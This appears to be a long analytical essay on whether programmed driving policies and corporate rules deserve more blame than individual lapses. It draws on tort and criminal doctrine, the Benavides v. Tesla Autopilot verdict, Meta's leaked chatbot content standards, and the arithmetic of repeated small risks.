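Lin developed the point in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016), using the example of a deer that runs into the road. The best response depends on what the animal is, how wet the road is, whether a lorry is close behind, what lies beyond the verge, who is in the car and whether anything is coming the other way. A startled driver has only a second or two and can't weigh all this. If he swerves into oncoming traffic and kills a family, Lin thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge him, because he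 acted without forethought or bad intent. Programmers, he wrote, "do not operate under the sanctuary of reasonable instincts". They can consider these factors in advance, and have to decide how much weight each deserves.

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids drew a similar contrast in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). They asked whether designers could learn much from the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. They found three important differences. The bystander decides alone and on the spot, whereas engineers, lawyers, ethicists and others decide together and in advance how a car will respond. Philosophers usually tell readers to ignore legal and moral responsibility in the trolley case, but designers of real cars can't ignore it. And the bystander knows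 for certain what each choice will do, whereas designers have to work with risks and guesses.

Having other people involved in a decision matters as well as having time to think. One member of a design team can notice what another has missed, while a driver who panics has nobody to correct him. At Ford, the people at each level of sign-off for the Pinto had a chance to object. A company that reviews a decision several times is less able to claim that it overlooked a problem than a person acting alone, at least if the reviewers had the relevant facts.

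This is a good reason to ask more of designers than of drivers in a crisis, but it applies much less to stop signs. A driver who approaches an empty junction at 10 mph isn't in an emergency and hasn't been startled. He can stop, and he usually knows he should. If he hits someone, he can't use the sudden-emergency doctrine any more than Tesla's programmers could. Lin's argument explains why a programmed swerve might attract more blame than a panicked one, but an ordinary rolling stop is a choice or a habit, so the driver's fault is closer to the programmer's.

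Some gap remains, because many lapses at stop signs have a partial excuse. The driver may be tired, distracted by a child in the back, or unable to see the sign behind a tree. People at a design meeting can't give these excuses for a function with seven conditions and a line in the settings menu.

Designers also know less than drivers about the particular situation. A driver can see that a boy at the kerb is looking at his phone. The programmer has to decide for every junction at once, from averages and categories, and relies on sensors to detect which category applies. Nyholm and Smids's third difference therefore counts partly in the designers' favour, since a decision made under uncertainty can be reasonable and still turn out badly. But designers know in advance that they will lack these facts, so they can leave a safety margin by making the car stop whenever there is doubt, or by not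 programming the exception.

Planning a harmful act can wrong the victim in a way that a hasty reaction could not. Lin imagines a car that is about to crash and can swerve into either of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet would probably do less harm, so a programmer who wants to minimise harm will program the car to hit that rider. A panicked driver who hit the same person would merely have been unlucky in where he steered. The programmer has made a rule that penalises people for taking care, which Lin compares to a targeting algorithm. Although the rule lowers the expected injuries, it gives the helmeted rider a complaint that the victim of a reflex doesn't have. But the complaint is about the rule's content, and a rule that didn't penalise people for taking care would not give rise to it, even if it were made with just as much forethought.

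Lin doesn't conclude that cars should always obey the law. In the 2013 article, he describes a small branch sticking out into a road with a double yellow line. If nothing is coming, a human driver crosses the line to go around it. A car programmed never to cross the line might stop abruptly and be hit from behind. Programmers who foresee the branch have as much time to think as those who programmed the rolling stop, and after thinking it through they may reasonably decide to have the car cross the line illegally.

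Software that learns its behaviour complicates the contrast. Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Will Teach Themselves to Save Lives* distinguishes programmers who write moral rules into a car beforehand from machines that learn by pursuing a goal, as game-playing programs do. It quotes Lin on what distinguishes a programmed choice: "One has forethought—and is a deliberate decision. The other is not." Yet developers who train a car on examples choose the examples, test the result and decide when to release it. They may not have thought about stop signs while collecting video of human drivers, but once they have watched the car roll over the line in testing, they have as much time to think about it as any programmer.

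### Near-certain harm to nobody in particular

Anyone who runs a large enough activity can predict that it will kill people. Around 40,000 people die on American roads in a typical recent year, so a carmaker whose vehicles do a tenth of the driving can expect crashes involving them to kill several thousand people a year. Engineers who widen a motorway or raise its speed limit can also forecast deaths. As a rule of thumb, bridge builders in the 1930s expected one worker to die for every million dollars spent. The Golden Gate Bridge cost about $35 million, and eleven men died building it. The chief engineer, Joseph Strauss, had hung a safety net under the deck, which caught nineteen others who might have died.

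Strauss had what lawyers call statistical knowledge, which is near-certainty that some people will be harmed, without knowing who, where or when. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who knowingly causes a death commits murder unless he has a defence. The Code's test for knowledge is practical certainty, which does not require him to know the victim's name. Read literally, the Code seems to make Strauss a murderer. Nobody thinks he was one, but it is hard to explain why he wasn't.

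Tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs, explicitly counts some knowledge of a consequence as intent. The American Law Institute's Restatements summarize American private law, and judges often follow them although they are not binding. Under section 1 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* (2010), a person intends a consequence if he acts with the purpose of producing it or "knowing that the consequence is substantially certain to result".

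The second part of that definition works well for small events. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy in Washington State moved a garden chair just as a woman was about to sit on it, and she fell and broke her hip. The state's Supreme Court said that even if he had not wanted to hurt her or play a trick, he would be liable for battery, the tort of intentional harmful contact, if he had known with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

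The drafters added a comment limiting the substantial-certainty test to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of potential victims within a localised area. Without this limit, the test would produce strange results when applied to a railway. A railway company can predict that its trains will hurt people over the years, just as a landowner who commissions a tower block can predict that some of the builders will be seriously injured, and a knife manufacturer can predict that some customers will cut themselves. The drafters gave these examples and concluded that none of the three intends the injuries.

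A federal judge in Maryland had already reasoned this way in *Shaw v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1997). A non-smoking lorry driver developed lung cancer after years of sharing a cab with a colleague who smoked, and he sued the cigarette maker for battery. The judge accepted that the company might know smoke from its cigarettes would reach some non-smokers, but held that this general knowledge was not enough to make the contact intentional.

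Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant took too little care, and the defendant can answer that further precautions would have cost too much or done too little good. That answer is usually unavailable in an intentional tort case. If statistical knowledge that people would be hurt counted as intent, a railway that took every sensible precaution would need a special defence for each injury, just as a man who throws a punch does. The limit in the comment lets courts consider whether the risk was reasonable. A company protected by that limit can still be liable for negligence or, as Ford was in *Grimshaw*, for conscious disregard.

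The limit doesn't protect every company that breaks rules as a policy. Most American workers injured on the job receive fixed compensation and can sue their employer only if it harmed them intentionally. In *Laidlow v. Hariton Machinery* (2002), a New Jersey firm had kept the safety guard on a rolling mill tied up for about thirteen years because work went faster without it. Managers had the guard lowered for government inspections and raised again afterward. A worker caught his hand in the machine and lost parts of several fingers. The state's Supreme Court let him take his claim of intentional wrong to a jury.

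The people at risk in that factory were the few who used one machine, clearly a small and localised group. It is less clear that injury was "substantially certain", because thirteen years had passed without one, although workers had reported close calls. The judges also gave weight to the deception of the inspectors, which showed that managers knew the open machine was forbidden and why, but did not show that they knew it would maim somebody.

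### Does adding up risks turn them into knowledge?

The law professor Kenneth Simons treats the problem most fully in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He contrasts a driver who goes through a junction aware that he is likely to hit a pedestrian with a developer who goes ahead with a large construction project, confident that some workers will be injured. Many areas of law treat the driver as much more culpable. Simons finds this surprisingly hard to explain, because the developer may be more certain of causing harm and may cause more of it.

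Simons defends the distinction, with qualifications. He favours, roughly, a rule that a person who creates many risks, none of which would count as knowing harm on its own, should not be treated as a knowing wrongdoer merely because the risks can be added together. The rule covers only how to classify the wrongdoer's state of mind, not how small risks add up or whether the total can be unacceptable when each part is acceptable.

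A rule like this is attractive because, without it, blame could depend purely on how a business is organised. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, there is about one death for every 110 people who drive 15,000 miles a year for fifty years. A delivery company whose vans cover a billion miles a year should expect twelve deaths annually, even if its drivers are no worse than anyone else. If the company dissolved and 40,000 self-employed drivers took over its rounds, about twelve people a year would still die, but no driver could foresee causing a death. Unless something like Simons's rule applied, the company's managers would be knowing killers, while the self-employed drivers would be innocent.

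Under the rule, managers can still be guilty of lesser faults. If the company's vans have bad brakes, each of their many journeys may be negligent or reckless. But the managers aren't assigned a higher level of culpability just because the company is large.

It is harder to apply to a coded exception. The delivery company's deaths come from millions of separate acts of driving by thousands of people, but a programmer who releases a rolling-stop function acts once, and no one at the company then decides anything at each junction. If we judge the release, near-certain harm might follow from a single decision, as it does when someone plants a bomb. If we judge each passage through a junction separately, the risk each time is tiny and the programmer looks like the delivery company. The facts don't settle which we should judge, and people who disagree about Tesla may be disagreeing about this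 without noticing.

The injuries in the Restatement's examples happen even when railways, building sites and kitchens operate lawfully and with reasonable care, and the only sure way to avoid them is to give up trains, towers and knives. If the delivery company tells its drivers to ignore stop signs and expected deaths rise from twelve a year to fifteen, it could prevent the extra three by withdrawing that instruction, and every parcel would still arrive, slightly later. A manager who points out that all transport kills people is defending only the other twelve deaths. This doesn't prove that the manager "knows" in the legal sense, but it removes the main reason for treating statistical knowledge leniently.

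### The case against the distinction

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, objects to the gentle treatment altogether. In *Knowing Killing and Environmental Law* (2006), she argues that officials who make decisions about pollution should give weight to the moral commitment not to kill people knowingly. Regulators often estimate how many deaths a limit on a pollutant would prevent, put a money value on them and compare it with the cost to industry. Heinzerling considers this procedure incompatible with the rule against knowing killing. On her view, if an official can state that a power station's emissions will kill twenty people a year, the operator who carries on is knowingly killing twenty people, even if neither the official nor the operator can name them.

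Anthony Moffa's *Environmens Rea* (2018) builds on her essay and considers whether officials could be criminally culpable for environmental policies. The title is a pun on *mens rea*, the legal term for a guilty mind. Moffa starts from the premise that law and morality universally condemn knowingly killing other people, and like her, he thinks it doesn't matter that the victims' identities are unknown.

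A person can surely kill knowingly without knowing who the victims will be. In 1955 Jack Graham hid dynamite in his mother's suitcase and blew up the airliner she was on over Colorado, killing all 44 people aboard. He had no reason to want the other 43 dead and need not have known who they were, but he still killed them knowingly.

The Restatement's limit arguably covers the passengers, since they were a small group in one place. But it is hard to see why size and distance should matter in themselves. Suppose a food wholesaler learns, after packing a million tins of soup, that one of them contains a lethal toxin. It can't tell which one, and it ships them all across a continent because destroying them would be expensive. Each customer faces a risk of one in a million, which is smaller than many risks people run every day without a thought, and the victim could be anybody. The limit would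 seem to exclude the wholesaler from the substantial-certainty test, along with the knife manufacturer, but most people would group the wholesaler with Graham.

The example suggests that a small class of victims in one place is a rough sign that the harm could be avoided without giving up much of value. When a person knows that harm will come to someone nearby and soon, he can usually prevent it by not doing one particular thing, which he seldom has a good reason to do. When the harm is scattered over decades and millions of people, preventing it usually means abandoning something valuable. The soup example is an exception because the victim is anonymous and far away, but the remedy is simple. The limit may still be a sensible rule for courts, since judges need something they can apply without deciding the merits of every industry, but it is not a very convincing account of what makes a person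 blameworthy.

Heinzerling's argument has a difficulty too, because it is unclear where it stops. If causing foreseeable anonymous deaths is knowing killing, and knowing killing is always forbidden, then governments may not build roads or permit driving at more than walking pace. She doesn't go that far, but calls her goal modest and asks that the commitment against knowing killing "play a role" in environmental decisions. But if it is one consideration among others, somebody has to decide how great a benefit, or what kind, could outweigh it. That brings back some form of weighing, even if it isn't done in dollars.

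Her view does make a trade look worse when it can harm people who don't benefit from it. A person who lives beside the power station breathes the fumes whether or not she buys the electricity. Similarly, at an all-way stop, the car's occupants save seconds while the pedestrian bears part of the risk. Road users who all drive, and all benefit from a higher speed limit, at least share both the benefit and the risk.

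Knowledge in criminal law means actual awareness, so a manager who sincerely believes a function is harmless doesn't knowingly hurt anyone, however foolish the belief. This appears to reward companies that avoid finding out. Courts can partly address this through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats a person who suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as knowing it. The doctrine suits existing facts, such as drugs in a suitcase, better than forecasts. Tesla told regulators that it knew of no crashes connected with the rolling stop, and no published document shows that its staff had estimated how many there would be. On that record, it would be hard to call them knowing wrongdoers under any of these theories, though they might still have been careless or reckless.

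### Foresight with and without a good reason

Smallpox vaccination shows that knowing an act will hurt people does little by itself to settle how wrong the act is. In the United States, the vaccine killed roughly one person for every million vaccinated for the first time. Doctors vaccinated about 14 million people in the country in 1968, and nine of them or their contacts died of complications. Nobody had caught smallpox there since 1949. The officials who ran the programme had plenty of time to think, and they knew within a narrow range how many people it would kill the next year.

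Officials continued routine vaccination because smallpox was still circulating abroad and a traveller could bring it back to an unprotected population. In 1965 the paediatrician C. Henry Kempe argued that this risk no longer justified the policy, and that routine vaccination was doing more harm than the disease. The US Public Health Service agreed in 1971 and recommended ending it. Officials had known about the deaths throughout. Kempe's dispute with them was over whether the protection was still worth nine lives a year, which depended on how likely an outbreak was and how quickly doctors could contain one.

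If the officials had carried on for another twenty years out of habit, they could not have pleaded surprise, panic or ignorance of the figures. Planning rules out these excuses, though a planner can still have others. A supplier may have lied about a sensor, or a superior may have threatened to dismiss anyone who objected. But someone who has thought about a violation for a year, knowing the likely injuries, mostly has to defend it as Musk defended the rolling stop, by arguing that it was right. Whether it was right depends on how large the danger was, who was exposed to it, what they got in return and how easily the planner could have avoided it.

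## When does the law blame an organisation for its policy and not for an employee's lapse?

A company rarely has one planner whose reasons and knowledge a court can examine. Engineers, lawyers and managers all contribute to a decision, and employees further down make mistakes of their own. If a company's driver daydreams through a stop sign and injures someone, the company usually has to pay, because employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. This rule is called *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). The victim gets the same compensation whether the driver was daydreaming or following instructions, but the difference matters when a court has to decide whether the organisation itself did wrong.

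American federal criminal law mostly doesn't distinguish between a company's policy and an employee's lapse. A corporation is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to an association promoting the city. His managers had twice told him to stay out of the boycott, and he said he had acted out of personal dislike for the supplier's representative. An appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction anyway, reasoning that a company can't clear itself by giving instructions it doesn't seriously enforce. Lawmakers and judges in other fields of law have tried to separate the two kinds of fault.

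### Policy, custom and standard procedure

In *Monell v. Department of Social Services of the City of New York* (1978), women who worked for the city challenged a policy that forced pregnant employees to take unpaid leave before they medically needed it. They sued under an 1871 civil rights statute that applies to any "person" who uses government authority to violate someone's constitutional rights, or causes such a violation. The U.S. Supreme Court had previously treated cities as completely immune from these suits. It now held that a city is liable when its own policy or custom causes the violation, but not merely because it employs the person who committed it.

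The justices read "causes" in the statute as requiring more than employing the wrongdoer. They also relied on the fact that the Congress of 1871 had rejected a proposal to make towns pay for damage done by rioters. A custom counts even if it "has not received formal approval" through official channels, so a city can't avoid liability by leaving a practice out of its written rules. Justice Stephen Breyer later argued that the Court should reconsider *Monell*, because separating a city's fault from its employees' had produced a very complicated body of law.

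In *Oklahoma City v. Tuttle* (1985), a police officer had shot dead a man who turned out to be carrying only a toy pistol. The trial judge told jurors that one unusually excessive use of force could be enough to show that the city had trained its officers badly. The jurors cleared the officer but awarded the man's widow $1.5 million against the city. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award because one employee's wrongful acts do not prove that a policy exists when that employee has no authority to make policy.

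A year later, in *Pembaur v. City of Cincinnati*, a single event was enough. Sheriff's deputies wanted to enter a doctor's clinic to find two witnesses but had no search warrant. They phoned for instructions, and the county prosecutor told them, through an assistant, to "go in and get" the witnesses. Officers chopped the door down with an axe. The Court ruled that the county could be liable because the prosecutor had the authority to decide the matter on its behalf. Policy in this legal sense therefore includes some decisions about a single occasion, as well as standing decisions. Repetition matters in these cases mainly as evidence that someone in charge made or accepted a choice.

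Employment lawyers use a test that depends more directly on regularity. In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government accused a national haulage company of keeping Black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of its better-paid long-distance driving jobs. Of the company's 1,828 long-distance drivers in 1971, eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames. The government had to prove that discrimination was the company's "standard operating procedure—the regular rather than the unusual practice". It did so with these figures and more than forty individual accounts.

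The statute let the government sue over a "pattern or practice" of discrimination. A single refusal to hire a Black driver might reflect only one manager's prejudice. Once the government proves a pattern, courts presume that the company rejected each affected applicant because of the practice, unless the company shows otherwise. Someone complaining of an isolated refusal must prove the discrimination in their own case.

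### How far up the fault must go

The Model Penal Code's rule for companies is narrower than the federal one. Under section 2.07, an ordinary employee's act can make a company guilty of a minor violation. For most serious crimes, prosecutors must show that the board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, requested, commanded, performed or "recklessly tolerated" the offence. A high managerial agent is someone with enough responsibility that a court can fairly take their conduct to represent the company's policy. Hawaii State Legislature's *Penal liability of corporations and unincorporated associations* has a very similar list. One reason for the limit is that shareholders bear the fine, and they have some influence over directors but almost none over a clerk.

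"Recklessly tolerated" covers a manager who knows that drivers are probably running stop signs and lets them continue, but not one who has no idea. A company whose managers never hear about problems can therefore be safer from prosecution than one with good internal reporting.

Britain had a similar but more severe problem. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer responsible for checking them had gone elsewhere, and the captain assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Captains had earlier asked for warning lights on the bridge, but managers ashore had dismissed the idea. A public inquiry blamed the whole company, yet the manslaughter case against it collapsed in 1990. Prosecutors had to show that one person senior enough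 to count as the company's "directing mind" was personally guilty of manslaughter, and they couldn't.

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removed that requirement. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and grossly breaches its duty of care, meaning that its conduct falls far below what one could reasonably expect. The way senior managers organised the work must be a substantial element in the breach. Jurors can therefore consider several managers' decisions together, even if no manager was guilty alone. They can also consider "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" that encouraged or tolerated safety failures.

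The first company convicted under the Act, in 2011, was Cotswold Geotechnical, which had only a handful of employees, after a pit collapsed on a young geologist. In such a small firm, one director might well have been the directing mind under the old law. A large company that leaves safety to its site managers can still argue that senior management played no substantial part. Harlow (2011), in *Corporate Criminal Liability for Homicide*, called the American legal framework ill fitting and largely ineffective, and proposed a statute that would make corporations directly liable for homicide.

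### Proving a policy that nobody wrote down

To show that the foreman who shrugs about safety harnesses has a policy, a prosecutor can start by counting how often his crew worked without them, but that count has to be compared with something. Four weeks after *Teamsters*, the Supreme Court considered which comparison to use in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. Black teachers made up 3.7 per cent of new hires in a suburban district near St. Louis. They made up 15.4 per cent of teachers in the surrounding area if the city was included and 5.7 per cent if it was not. The justices sent the case back for a lower court to decide which comparison was fair.

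The prosecutor can also show that the company tolerated the breaches. For example, supervisors may have walked past unharnessed men every day, or the company may have had a written harness rule but never disciplined anyone for ignoring it. Australia's federal Criminal Code lets prosecutors prove a company's fault through a "corporate culture" that encouraged or tolerated the offence. The Attorney-General's Department's guide to the Code gives the definition of corporate culture as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company or in the relevant part of it. The foreman's shrug could count as an attitude within part of the company, although he is probably too junior to represent its policy under the Model Penal Code.

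Failure to correct is often the most persuasive evidence, because it shows that someone received a warning and had time to act. American courts can require the warnings to match the later harm closely. John Thompson spent 18 years in prison in Louisiana, 14 of them on death row, after New Orleans prosecutors withheld a laboratory report on blood evidence. A jury awarded him $14 million for the district attorney's failure to train his staff. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four. Louisiana courts had thrown out four convictions in the ten years before Thompson's trial because the same office had withheld evidence, but the majority thought those cases too different to put the district attorney on notice, since none involved scientific or physical evidence. That standard is too strict, because a manager who learns that his staff hide evidence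 has a reason to train them, whatever kind of evidence it is.

Sometimes, though, no one has decided that employees should break the rule. A delivery company's sales team promises parcels within an hour, its planners leave no spare time in any round, and its personnel office dismisses drivers who are often late. Meanwhile, the safety officer reminds everyone to obey the speed limit. Drivers speed all day, although each department can defend what it did.

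One response is to add together what everyone knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank failed to report that a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once. An appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them. This works for a duty to report facts, but adding up knowledge can't turn several separate decisions into a decision to speed. The delivery company is to blame for organising its work badly, which is roughly the fault that the 2007 Act covers. Its fault becomes more like a deliberate policy once managers are shown the speeding records and don't change the schedule.

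### Autopilot and the driver who looked away

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system that steered and controlled speed but needed human supervision. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he dropped his phone during a call to an airline and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

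McGee's part was a lapse. He told police he had looked down for his phone, and he accepted that driving safely was his job. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. The case against Tesla concerned decisions it had made long before. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) notes that the owner's manual restricted Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads. But Tesla let drivers use it on two-lane country roads like the one McGee was on.

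The lawyers for Benavides's family and Angulo criticised Tesla for not including three features. Geofencing would have prevented McGee from using Autopilot on that road. A camera could have checked whether he was watching the road, whereas Tesla relied on detecting his hands on the wheel. Automatic braking for hazards outside its lane might have stopped the car before it reached the Tahoe. The lawyers also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

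McGee's record helped their case. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", which disabled Autopilot after repeated warnings about inattention. He often restored it by pulling over and shifting into park, then drive. He had already received one strikeout on the fatal journey. Tesla had recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

Florida allows punitive damages against a carmaker only for a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". Judge Beth Bloom decided before trial that a jury could find this of Tesla. She noted that after an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for, and Tesla had not replied. She also cited evidence that Tesla had the technology to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads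 and had refused to do so.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Compensation came to $129 million, of which Tesla owed $42.57 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. McGee had already settled with the victims, so only Tesla was on trial, and the verdict does not show that the jurors thought he deserved no punishment.

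Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that its car had met every industry standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale had all three features. It relied on *Tesla v. Banner*, a February 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Judge Bloom had treated *Banner* as a different kind of case, partly because its evidence was less developed. Tesla replied that the *Banner* plaintiff had also completed discovery, the stage at which each side obtains the other's evidence, and had made much the same accusations. It added that the judge's later rulings had stopped the jury from using the safety board's conclusions, Elon Musk's public statements or Tesla's handling of the crash data as grounds for punishment. That left only how Tesla had developed Autopilot and responded to earlier accidents.

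Tesla also cited a document showing that its engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Tesla offered this as proof of care, along with the warnings and strikeouts it had introduced. But the document is also evidence that Tesla foresaw the misuse that contributed to Benavides's death. It helps Tesla only if the precautions were a serious attempt to prevent that misuse, and the strikeout was a weak precaution because a driver could cancel it by shifting into park.

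The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) objects more broadly. The Chamber and its allies argue that juries judge old designs with hindsight. They also argue that Tesla could have reduced its liability by leaving out a technology that can save lives, since the plaintiffs claimed only that a car with Autopilot needed the three features, not that every car did. The incentive to leave it out is real, but a system that steers for the driver can also encourage him to look away, as federal regulators concluded about Autopilot. It is therefore reasonable to ask its maker for precautions that an ordinary car doesn't need. The plaintiffs' case was weaker on causation, because their own experts admitted that McGee might have been distracted without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it.

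In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Part of the dispute is over how to calculate the cap on punitive damages. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensation, which would allow $387 million if the court counts the full $129 million, but $127.71 million if it counts only Tesla's share. In July, Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked the court to cancel the award or apply the lower cap. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

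### Meta's written permission

After Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram chatbots in August 2025, Meta had less room than Tesla to argue about what it had decided. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and set out which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters article, which Global News reprinted as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

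The rules also permitted compliments on a child's attractiveness, though not language presenting a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to invent a false medical story about a living member of the British royal family if it added a disclaimer. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

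Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that such conversations should never have been allowed. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta had not changed other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to release the revised document.

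The Wall Street Journal had already reported in April that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual roleplay with users who said they were teenagers, and Meta had dismissed the newspaper's testing as "manufactured". A company can use that defence for a stray output, because chatbots are unpredictable and a determined tester can often provoke something bad, but not for a rule that its own staff have approved. Senator Edward Markey criticised the approval in a letter to Meta, calling it "inexplicable" that the passage had ever been in the document, even if it was an error. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation within a day or so of the story.

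Meta's explanation has some basis. People who approve 200 pages may not read every example, and according to the document, acceptable answers were not always "ideal or even preferable". The document permitted chatbots to flirt with children but did not order them to. Under the Model Penal Code, though, permission is enough to count as authorising an offence if the conduct is an offence and the person giving permission is senior enough. The separate limit for children under 13 also makes a simple slip harder to believe, because somebody had apparently thought about where to set it.

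Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that there is a moral difference between a platform letting users post troubling material and producing it itself. Meta's rules covered its own product's output, so Meta could not blame a user as Tesla blamed McGee.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found the contents grim, but noted that such documents are among the best descriptions of how these systems should behave. If companies conclude from Meta's embarrassment that written rules are dangerous, they may write fewer. Their contractors would still have to decide which answers to accept during training. An investigator with access to those decisions could infer the standard from the pattern, much as the government did from the haulage company's lists of drivers.

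## Can a risk be acceptable once and wrong when repeated a million times?

A company's policy applies on many occasions, most of which harm nobody. Its defenders can point to the small risk on any one occasion, while its critics point to the total risk. Simons's rule about knowledge doesn't settle who is right, because a firm can be wrong to run many small risks regardless of what a court thinks the firm knew.

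### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose one rolling stop has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone. The figure is invented, but it is small enough that few drivers would worry about it on a single trip. Call this probability p. The chance that one stop kills nobody is 1 − p. If the stops are independent of each other, the chance that n of them all pass without a death is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one death is:

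1 − (1 − p)^n

The expected number of deaths is simply n × p.

| Rolling stops | Chance of at least one death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 million | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 100 million | 63% | 1 |
| 1 billion | 99.995% | 10 |
| 10 billion | practically 100% | 100 |

Once a policy is almost certain to kill someone, the chance of at least one death is a poor measure of how bad the policy is. Beyond a billion stops, that chance can hardly rise, but expected deaths keep growing in proportion to the number of stops. A policy that will probably kill a hundred people is worse than one that will probably kill ten, although each is almost certain to kill someone.

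If one rolling stop in 100 million kills someone, a fleet of 50,000 cars, each rolling through ten stops a day, would kill one person every 200 days on average. A single driver with the same habit would make about 182,500 rolling stops in fifty years and have roughly a 1 in 550 chance of killing someone.

But a million drivers who have never met, each rolling through a hundred stops, also produce 100 million rolling stops and one expected death. They endanger pedestrians exactly as much as the fleet does, so scale alone can't separate a policy from a large number of lapses. Scale does make the programmer's decision more important than any one driver's, because the programmer could prevent the whole expected death and each driver only a millionth of it. But this is a difference in quantity, like the difference between stealing a thousand wallets and stealing one, and explaining it doesn't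 require a theory of policies.

### One mistake in every car

So far, everybody in the example has known the risk. In practice, drivers and programmers have to judge when rolling through is safe, and some judge badly. Suppose a rolling stop is practically harmless with good judgement, but has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone with bad judgement, such as not allowing for children behind parked cars. Suppose also that any driver or programmer has a 10 per cent chance of judging badly. The average risk is still 1 in 100 million.

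Now suppose a million drivers each roll through a thousand stops, a billion in all. About 100,000 of them will have the bad habit, and together they will kill about ten people. Because the total depends on so many separate judgements, it will nearly always fall between four and seventeen. If cars running a single program roll through the same billion stops, there is a 90 per cent chance that the program is sound and nobody dies, and a 10 per cent chance that every car has the flaw and about a hundred people die.

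| | A million drivers | One program |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody dies | about 0.005% | 90% |
| Chance of 50 deaths or more | practically zero | about 10% |

The single program is much less likely to kill anyone at all. Someone who objects to policies because they make a death certain should, in this example, object to the drivers. The program poses a danger that the drivers don't, because one error in it can multiply the harm tenfold, with no drivers of better judgment to offset it.

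It isn't obvious that the wider spread makes the program worse. The hundredth victim loses no more than the first, and the deaths would happen at different junctions over months or years, so no hospital would face them all at once. The program also has a practical advantage, because its maker can find a shared error and correct it with a software update, which nobody can do for 100,000 drivers with a bad habit. If the maker investigates every fatal crash and switches the function off after the fifth, a flawed program kills five people instead of a hundred, and the expected toll falls from ten deaths to half a death.

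But the maker has to look for the flaw, and deaths are too rare to reveal it quickly. Even with the flaw, there is about a 90 per cent chance that a million rolling stops would cause no deaths. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below 1 in 100 million, the maker would need about 300 million stops without a death. This is another reason the absence of known crashes was weak evidence that Tesla's function was safe. Near misses are far more common than deaths, so a careful maker would count those.

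Uncertainty of this kind can make a cautious option the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor called Jill has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should prescribe drug A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would be better. A programmer who makes the car stop fully at every sign is in a similar position. The full stop will turn out to be unnecessary at most junctions, but the programmer doesn't know which ones.

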